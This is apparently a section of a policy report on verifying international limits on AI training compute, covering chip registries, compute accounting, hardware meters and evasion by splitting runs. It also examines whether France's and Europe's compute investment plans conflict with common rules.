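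A cheat could also split a training run among several small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are much smaller than frontier ones, and nobody knows whether the method can keep up with the frontier. But a state that wanted to hide a run would accept somewhat slower training, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

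### Who holds and uses them

Many chips have a known owner, but the owner is often not the user. Cloud providers know who pays them, and their billing records show how many chips each customer rented and for how long. Ansari rates these records as usable now and formal identity checks as nearly ready. A rival could use the records to see which developers are expanding and how fast, so companies and governments would probably be reluctant to share them.

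Without those records, outsiders have to estimate. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimated that rented foreign compute made up two-fifths of China's supply. Later that month, ChinaTalk used a new model and lowered its estimate to about one-fifth. The new model also suggests that rented chips make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced AI systems, equal to about 1.2 million H100s.

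A customer can also stay below a reporting threshold by splitting a job among several providers. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP training run for the language model BLOOM could have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Detecting this requires comparing records from different providers. The ICGC's registry could do that across borders, which no national registry can do alone.

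Published models offer some evidence of which chips were used to train them. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers, and it splits this work among a chip's processing units in a way that leaves a pattern, which depends on how many units the chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132, and its newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Researchers at UnemploymentLabs found the Blackwell pattern in DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1 and other Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. The pattern can't show where the chips were or who owned them, and the method works only on models that anyone can download.

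### What the chips compute

Inspectors who know about a cluster still have to rule out a forbidden training run on it. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the owner logs what every chip did and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

A low limit is also harder to check at declared sites, because the owner has to account for more of the chips' time. The Canadian cluster's 25,000 chips provide 219 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy all of them for 278 hours and use 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3.2% of the year's total. To rule out one such run, the owner has to account for about 97% of the chip-hours. That share rises to 99.7% for a run of 10^24 FLOP and falls to about 68% for a run of 10^26.

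Someone also has to check that the log is true. Power and network measurements can distinguish training from other work without revealing code. Classifiers using these signals have identified training with 95% accuracy, but Ansari notes that the users in those tests weren't trying to deceive anyone. An error rate of 5% is also too high when a violation requires only 3% of the hours.

Inspectors could instead repeat a random sample of the logged work and compare the results. This would give much stronger evidence, but it requires the developer's code and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and they admit this is a lot to ask. In the design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in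 encrypted form. The system could in principle use existing AI hardware and off-the-shelf parts, and it needs no chips that both sides trust, but it does need guards and inspectors to make sure nobody has rewired the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from Oxford, proposes another way to gather evidence of what a declared cluster is doing, and it too leaves finding undeclared compute to other methods.

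Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical without looking at the code. They could divide a cluster into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text of a model's answers, but not the much larger streams of data that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. It would be less effective against newer training methods, which can work with about a hundredth of the usual communication between chips.

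The most ambitious method is to put a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip to count the chip's operations. The H100 already has counters that could do this, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take another four years to become widespread. Ansari's main finding is that the methods most useful for a treaty, including these meters, are also the least ready.

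Ansari argues that the meters would not have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves marks that an inspector can later find. A state with a good laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but altering thousands would be implausibly expensive. A weakness inserted at the design stage or in the factory is a more serious threat, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

### Disclosing how companies divide their compute

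Even an accurate log of training runs would miss much of the work that improves AI. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that frontier companies regularly report how much of their compute they use for AI research and development, for safety research and for serving outside customers. Third-party auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants AI development to slow down and sees the disclosures as the first step, though he says he has medium confidence in the argument.

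The auditors would check that a company's declared chips are doing what the company says, and that it has no other chips. Lifland argues that rules that don't mention compute also depend on the second check. Suppose a company has to wait three months before its own staff can use a new model. An auditor can confirm that the model isn't running on the declared chips, but the rule fails if the company runs it on hidden ones.

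Lifland would rather limit research compute than only delay training runs. During a delay, researchers can keep finding better algorithms, and their next large run brings a sudden jump in capability. He calls this unused progress a "software overhang" and warns that China could steal it. A limit on research compute would also slow the discovery of those algorithms.

Lifland gives the example of a 10% cap on the share of compute used for AI research and development. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could still use 100,000 of them for this work, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Its allowance would also grow whenever it bought more chips. A percentage cap therefore limits how many experiments a company can run at once, but preventing very large training runs would still require a separate limit in FLOP.

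The categories could also cause disputes. A company might label an experiment as safety research even though it also makes the model more capable, and a model that serves customers can also help the company's own engineers write code. Auditors would need common definitions, which the ICGC could write. The White House Accord's external auditors have no duty to examine compute.

Rivals would learn from the published split how much a company invests in its next model compared with serving its current ones. That is sensitive, but much less so than code or model weights. The auditors' access is the larger obstacle, because Chinese and American companies would each have to open their machines to people trusted by the other country's government.

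### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Belfield modelled his International AI Agency on the IAEA, and the comparison is useful for the early steps. Enriched uranium and advanced chips are both scarce physical goods made in expensive facilities. Inspectors can count both and trace them from a small number of producers. The IAEA compares records of declared material with what inspectors find on site, much as a chip registry with inspections would. It also supplements visits with cameras and satellite images, as an AI agency would.

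The comparison with nuclear inspections fails because compute is harder to detect and to set limits on than nuclear material. Border guards can detect uranium by its radiation, but a chip in a suitcase looks like any other electronics. The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb is also nearly constant. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon, and its rules can rely on that figure for decades, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

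AI chips are also general-purpose. A power station needs uranium enriched to a few per cent, while a bomb needs a much higher level, so inspectors can measure the difference. But the same H100 can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon without any physical change. An AI agency would therefore have to monitor how chips are used from day to day, for which the nuclear regime's site visits and material counts aren't enough.

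Private companies own most AI chips, and the code and data on those chips are among the companies' most valuable assets. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for inspecting them, because its inspectors visit commercial plants that handle chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. The convention sorts chemicals by risk and lets a member state request an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. But chemical inspectors can sample a substance without learning how a company designs its products, while an inspector who reads an AI developer's training code may learn how the developer builds its models.

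The last difference is that model weights are information, so a thief can copy them without removing the original, which is impossible with plutonium. Ansari notes that the files for frontier models can reach terabytes, which may make a theft easier to detect, but counting chips or materials cannot recover a stolen copy.

### Whether compute still tracks danger

Even if everyone obeyed an agreement on compute, it would fail if dangerous models could be built with less compute than it restricts. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency from better algorithms. At that rate, a model that needs a cluster of 100,000 H100s today would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in a little over four. A cluster of 100,000 is hard to hide, but satellites can't distinguish one of 1,000 from a hospital.

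The secure meters in Ansari's paper would take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread. By then the same model would need between 15 and 240 H100s. Meters would still work on a cluster that small, because each one monitors its own chip. But they wouldn't cover older chips without meters, and a few hundred of those would be enough for the model.

Measuring training compute also leaves out improvements that developers make after or outside the main training run. Developers can change what a model does with further training, which usually takes less than 1% of the original compute. They can also distil a large, unreleased model into a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as a loophole in current law.

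A growing share of capability comes from running models for longer. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 1,000-token answer from a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model reasons for 100,000 tokens first, the same question takes about 100 times as much. The longer reasoning may solve a problem that the short answer got wrong, but the amount of compute used to train the model is the same. Lifland's disclosures would provide audited figures for how much compute each company devotes to this kind of use.

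Copying weakens the link between compute and capability too. According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models are only six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests, despite the large American lead in compute. Chinese developers have learned a great deal from American models, and a developer who can copy needs less compute than the one who went first.

Most of the leading Chinese companies also release their best models for anyone to download. 80,000 Hours expects that within months China will match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose abilities raised national security concerns. If the Chinese developer releases its matching model too, people could run and modify it with far less compute than it took to train, and no later limit on training could undo this.

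Supporters of compute limits can reply that members could lower the training threshold as algorithms improve, and count the compute used for running models as well as for training them. Scher and colleagues' draft would go further and ban some of the research that reduces the compute needed for training. If such a ban slowed algorithmic progress from a factor of three each year to a factor of 1.5, the cluster needed to train a model of a given capability would take nearly six years instead of two to shrink from 100,000 chips to 10,000.

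The reply is reasonable, but each change makes checking harder. If the threshold is ten times lower, a site one-tenth the size can break the rules in the same time, and inspectors can tolerate only a tenth as many unexplained chip-hours. The rules would also cover more universities and ordinary businesses. Counting the compute that serves customers would put nearly every commercial data centre under some form of monitoring, and Ansari finds almost no research on how to do that monitoring. One partial answer, from Scher and Thiergart, is to keep a model's weights in a secure data centre and monitor how people use the model there, but this is impossible if the developer has already published the weights.

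How much these problems matter depends on which danger an agreement is meant to reduce. Compute is still a good target if governments mainly fear what the next and largest models could do, because training those models takes sites that satellites can see. If they mainly fear that more people will gain an existing ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, a limit on training gives them perhaps a few years to prepare. They would have to use that time to put other protections in place, such as securing model weights against theft and screening orders for dangerous biological materials.

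## Whether national investment plans such as France's conflict with common rules

A government that is spending heavily to get more compute might not want an international agreement on compute, even if inspectors could check it. Behrens and colleagues raised this problem in 2024 with the example of France, which planned to invest massively in AI to unlock growth and become a world leader. They contrasted France with the United States and China, which were introducing rules requiring developers to disclose information about training. They wrote that an international framework would have to respect national interests and still be effective.

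Since then France has planned for much more computing power, but it has also moved towards common rules. On 9 November 2026 it issued a declaration on AI safety with several other governments. Six days later President Emmanuel Macron set a goal of one gigawatt of new computing capacity for Europe. The declaration is compatible with this goal because nothing in it would limit the new capacity. Stricter rules would be harder to reconcile with the goal.

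### The French report of March 2024

Behrens and colleagues took their example from the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), a report requested by the French government. The commission proposed public investment of €5 billion a year for five years, about 0.3% of public spending. It wanted to make France a major location for computing power. The state would simplify the procedures for building computing centres, guarantee them users, and give a tax credit for training models.

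The commission estimated that automation could double France's economic growth for some years, which would make GDP €250 billion to €420 billion higher after ten years. Even the lower figure is ten times the plan's total cost. But this gain would come from using AI throughout the economy, which French companies could do with imported models. A limit on training in France would therefore cost the country much less than the estimated gain, provided other countries kept selling it access to their models.

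The commission warned that a country with little control over the technology becomes dependent on others, and that France risked "losing control of our future". Avoiding that dependence is a stronger reason than growth for France to resist limits on training.

However, the same report recommends a World AI Organization. A coalition of like-minded countries would found it, and governments, companies and civil society would run it together. It would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. Behrens and colleagues used the report as evidence of a competing national priority, but the organisation it recommends would have more authority than the ICGC, at least over AI models.

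The two proposals respond to different dangers. Behrens and colleagues want to prevent extreme risks. The French commission dismissed "horror scenarios" about today's systems and worried more about a few countries and companies controlling the technology. A government that shares the commission's view has reason to join a body that would spread compute more evenly, but little reason to accept limits on training.

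The commission's proposed "1% AI" scheme would even need something like the ICGC's registry. Everyone who invests in computing power internationally would offer 1% of it to developing countries, and checking that they had done so would require knowing how much compute each investor had.

Even so, French objections extended to reporting requirements. President Biden's executive order told American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. According to *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024), the commission saw this as a way to slow foreign developers, help economic espionage and reinforce American dominance. France had also nearly caused the EU's AI Act to fail by trying to weaken its rules on powerful models.

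The ICGC would ask cluster owners for much the same information about their customers. But France would help govern the body that received the reports, and would see other members' reports as well as supplying its own. This addresses the complaint about American dominance better than the one about espionage, because a French developer's rivals might still learn about its training runs.

### From the Paris summit to the gigawatt

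The series of AI summits changed its name from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" when it came to Paris in February 2025. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, which The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* describes as private money. He had told French newspapers that AI was a "battle for independence" and that Europe might adopt too many rules to be able to innovate, according to TRT Global's *Emmanuel Macron veut une Europe leader de l’IA*. He also announced 35 new data-centre sites, including a project with the United Arab Emirates worth €30 billion to €50 billion.

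The summit's final statement contained little about safety. In *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, Olson contrasts it with the two earlier summits, where large AI companies agreed to have their systems tested. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States refused, and its vice president, JD Vance, complained of excessive regulation. Britain refused partly because it found the statement too vague about global governance.

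France's investment drive may explain why the statement was so weak, but it does not explain why the United States stayed out. The American government rejected a statement with almost no obligations, so it would probably have rejected a stricter one too. China signed the statement, which was mostly about opportunity and consistent with China's own proposals to spread AI to more countries.

Investors have since promised France more money. At Choose France, the government's investment summit, the Japanese group SoftBank presented a plan in 2026 to invest up to €75 billion. The totals are not comparable, and some may overlap.

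| Plan | Amount | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| French commission's proposal (March 2024) | €25 billion over five years | The French state |
| Paris summit announcement (February 2025) | €109 billion | Private investors |
| EU plan (February 2025) | €200 billion | €150 billion from large companies |
| SoftBank's plan (2026) | Up to €75 billion | SoftBank |
| One gigawatt for Europe (November 2026) | About €50 billion over five years | Not settled |

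None of these amounts is money already spent. In June 2026, Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* gave reasons to doubt that companies would deliver all they had pledged in France. Investors were also unsure what to expect from the National Rally, the right-wing party likely to reach the second round of the next presidential election. The party supports faster permits for data centres, but one observer said it often changes its mind about technology.

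Foreign money also does little for independence if the investor decides who may use the chips. *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (Njeh, 2026) reports that Macron's November plan addresses this by reserving part of the computing capacity for European users. Macron wants a gigawatt of capacity by the end of 2028 and said it would allow Mistral, the leading French AI developer, to stay in the competition or go further. The timetable is tight because five years of fundraising would continue until late 2031, almost three years after the deadline. Macron said he would defend the strategy in the EU budget negotiations.

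In early December, eight European companies (Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens) agreed to work together on AI projects. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Mistral and ASML would develop computing capacity for advanced models and critical infrastructure in Europe. ASML, a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, would therefore also help build computing capacity. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth a little over €3 billion in total, far less than the €50 billion that Macron wants for the gigawatt.

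### What France has signed

France's position on AI regulation changed in 2026. In June Macron called regulation imperative. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports that in November he told the newspaper *Les Échos* that France was helping to create the beginnings of regulation for frontier AI and would push the Americans and Canadians to follow.

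Other governments had gone further in September. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement that asked UN members to explore creating an international institution. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems crossed "capability thresholds". Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the statement. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that France, Britain, China and the United States were not among the signatories.

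France's own text followed on 9 November, after a video meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) are two names for the same document. Its signatories make three main commitments:

1. They will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format.
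2. Developers will disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will also build in ways to shut down a model, including during training and internal use.
3. Governments, companies and researchers will share information about serious incidents, and governments will provide confidential channels for whistleblowers.

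The declaration does not mention compute, chips or data centres. A developer would have to disclose what its model can do, but the owner of the cluster would not have to report anything. The commitment on shutdowns covers internal use, such as OpenAI's test, but outsiders might not know that a training run was under way and so might be unable to ask the developer to stop it.

The list of signatories grew within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The companies that signed include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Microsoft signed. Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

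The published versions also differ on verification, which matters for compute governance. In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification", but the Canadian version omits the last item. None of the three gives a method for verification or names a body to carry it out.

Macron later described the declaration's commitments as stronger than they are. According to Njeh, he said that independent auditors would examine models before release and that every state would receive their published conclusions. The declaration calls for independent evaluation over a model's life but does not clearly require it before release, and developers can withhold sensitive findings.

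*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety organisation CeSIA considers the declaration too weak. It contains no common limits on risk. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026), and Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The declaration is evidence that France will accept some common duties for developers. It does not show whether France would accept duties for the owners of compute, because nobody asked France to do so.

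### What different rules would mean for the gigawatt

The planned gigawatt makes it possible to estimate what France would give up under stricter rules. Sastry and colleagues' figure for a large cluster works out at 1.25 kilowatts for each H100, before networking and cooling. With those included, 1.4 kilowatts is a reasonable assumption. One gigawatt would then run about 700,000 H100s, or 28 times as many as the Canadian cluster in the earlier examples. If they all worked together at 40% utilisation:

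700,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (2.8 × 10^20) = 3.6 × 10^4 seconds, or about 10 hours

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take four days, and one of 10^27 FLOP about 41 days. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 14 hours instead of 10. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so a site built in 2028 would probably be faster than these estimates. But Macron's goal is for Europe's total capacity, and the chips may be spread across several sites and spend much of their time serving users.

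| What the rules ask for | Effect on a gigawatt of European compute |
|---|---|
| Reporting | The owner declares the location, capacity and users, and can build and train as planned |
| Common standards | Developers take agreed precautions with large models |
| Inspection | Outsiders check the owner's records or machines |
| A cap of 10^26 FLOP | Each training run has to end after about four days |
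| A cap of 10^24 FLOP | Each training run has to end after about an hour |

Of the common rules, a reporting requirement would burden France least. A gigawatt of power supply is too large to hide, and Macron has already announced it. A list of users and what they do would be more sensitive, because it could reveal Mistral's training plans to its competitors and expose defence work at Airbus, which makes military aircraft.

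Common standards would add little to the EU's AI Act, which already applies in France. But the gigawatt of computing power in France's plans would make the Act's slow notification a bigger problem, because training runs could finish sooner. A lawful notice that arrived after six days would come halfway through a 12-day run, but more than five days after the end of a 10-hour run.

Inspections would make the conflict serious. Macron wants European capacity so that European companies depend less on the United States, but inspectors from a body that included American officials could learn what those companies were doing. France might accept inspectors from countries without a large AI industry, or audits in which confidential data never leaves the site.

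A cap would restrict the use that Macron stressed when he announced the plan, which is to let Mistral compete at the frontier. The site would still have value under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, because it could complete 88 training runs of the largest permitted size in a year, or spend most of its time serving customers. A cap that also bound American companies would help Mistral compete, because its rivals could no longer train larger models than it could. Under the lower cap of 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the site would be far larger than anyone needed for training, and its owners would have to earn their money from running models.

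### Other countries that want their own compute

France's plans are not unusual. In March 2024, two months before Behrens and colleagues asked the G7 to found the ICGC, the G7's own industry ministers discussed how to pool their resources and provide more computing power, according to *G7 nations exploring cooperating on AI compute* (Hemmadi, 2024).

Canada has combined investment with calls for international rules more openly than France. Ahead of its autumn 2026 budget, the government announced it would invest C$1.6 billion in the Canadian developer Cohere. "We're building it right here in the right way," Prime Minister Mark Carney said, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Canada also signed both the September call and the Paris declaration. It is putting C$150 million, less than a tenth of the sum for Cohere, into Yoshua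 Bengio's work on safer AI, according to Karadeglija (2026) in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

Carney has also tried to bring the largest owners of compute into the discussion. Standing next to Macron on a September visit to the French islands of Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, he urged the United States, China and France to cooperate with Canada on regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*.

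The signatories of the September call included governments with AI ambitions, which suggests that national investment does not make governments oppose common rules. Among them were Canada and the United Arab Emirates, which is helping to pay for data centres in France. The European Commission's president also signed, 19 months after the EU announced its €200 billion plan. France had similar ambitions and did not sign, so something other than investment must explain the difference. The evidence is limited, though, because the leaders only asked UN members to "explore" an institution, which committed them to very little.

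The EU has less compute than these sums suggest. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts its share of the world total at 5%, compared with about 75% for the United States and 15% for China. An earlier French policy paper, from geopolitique.eu (2025), put Europe's share at 4%. These estimates use different methods from Epoch AI's, but all show Europe far behind.

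Researchers from Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Sweden wrote the blueprint. They want middle-sized economies, which they call "AI bridge powers", to build frontier models together by pooling their compute, talent and data. They count more than €20 billion of planned capacity in the EU's AI factories and "gigafactories", which are large computing centres that public and private money would support. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

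They argue that a state without such models must either use foreign systems and risk coercion by the country that supplies them, or do without and fall behind. The American order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 made the risk of coercion more concrete. At the December summit, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies, and that Europe should invest where dependence is most dangerous.

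CeSIA, a French organisation, helped to write the blueprint and a year later criticised the Paris declaration as too weak. It therefore wants its region to build frontier AI and wants firmer rules for everyone who builds it. These aims are consistent if the new developer also accepts the rules.

A joint project could still make restraint harder for others. In the assurance game described earlier, a state held back if it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to do the same. Suppose a state benefits from restraint only if every other developer state also holds back, and each is 80% likely to do so, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is 80% with one rival, 64% with two and 41% with four, which is below the 50% threshold. If the new developers belonged to one project with one policy, they would add one decision to the game instead of several. This is an argument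 for pooling compute rather than building it country by country.

Pooling has its own difficulties. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that middle powers would struggle to act together, and that Washington might see an independent supply of AI as a challenge to American security. Washington could then draw individual countries away with separate deals. Companies and governments would also have to agree on where to put the chips, and each country would prefer to have them at home.

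### Whether latecomers would resist limits or want them

Governments that are behind in AI may resist common limits because these would keep them behind, or they may want common rules because they depend on foreign models and cannot control the risks alone. French policy contains evidence for both explanations.

France tried to weaken the AI Act's rules on powerful models, and its commission treated an American reporting duty as an attempt to hold others back. Pouget warned that France would have to convince other countries it was not just protecting its own AI companies. However, these events are from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents had broken into other companies' computers. The United States had also imposed the reporting duty by itself.

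The evidence that latecomers want rules is more recent but involves smaller commitments. France and Canada have promised to share information and develop common tests, which their companies can do without giving up any compute. Macron says he will never pit regulation against innovation, because people will not adopt AI they don't trust. This is a good argument for testing models but not for capping compute, since customers rarely need to know how much compute a developer used.

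As with China, whether the plans conflict with common rules depends largely on the kind of limit. A freeze on total compute would block the planned gigawatt of capacity entirely and keep the United States at 15 times the EU's compute, by the blueprint's figures.

A limit on the size of training runs could help Europe. The cost of training leading models rises by a factor of about 2.4 each year, according to geopolitique.eu. At that rate, a group of countries with enough money for 20 frontier training runs today could pay for only three or four in two years, and for less than one after three and a half years. The blueprint's warning that "the window is closing" follows from this growth. If a common limit stopped the largest runs from growing, the cost of matching them would stop rising and would fall as chips improved.

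France might still hesitate, because it would have to trust that American and Chinese companies were keeping to the limit. If France stopped at 10^26 FLOP while they secretly continued, it would fall even further behind.

The timing of a cap would also matter, because it would apply to a site that France will not finish building until the end of 2028 at the earliest. Once the site is finished, France could accept a limit at a level its own developers had already reached, much as it joined the NPT after building nuclear weapons. A government that expects to catch up soon has a reason to support talks on limits but delay their conclusion.

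For a registry, the conflict Behrens and colleagues saw is mostly over who may read the reports. France could list its new sites without changing its plans for them, and might gain from a public record of how much compute American companies own. The ICGC could make this easier by publishing totals for each country and keeping the names of users confidential. It would still have to persuade the French government, which has so far signed declarations about models but none about the compute they use.
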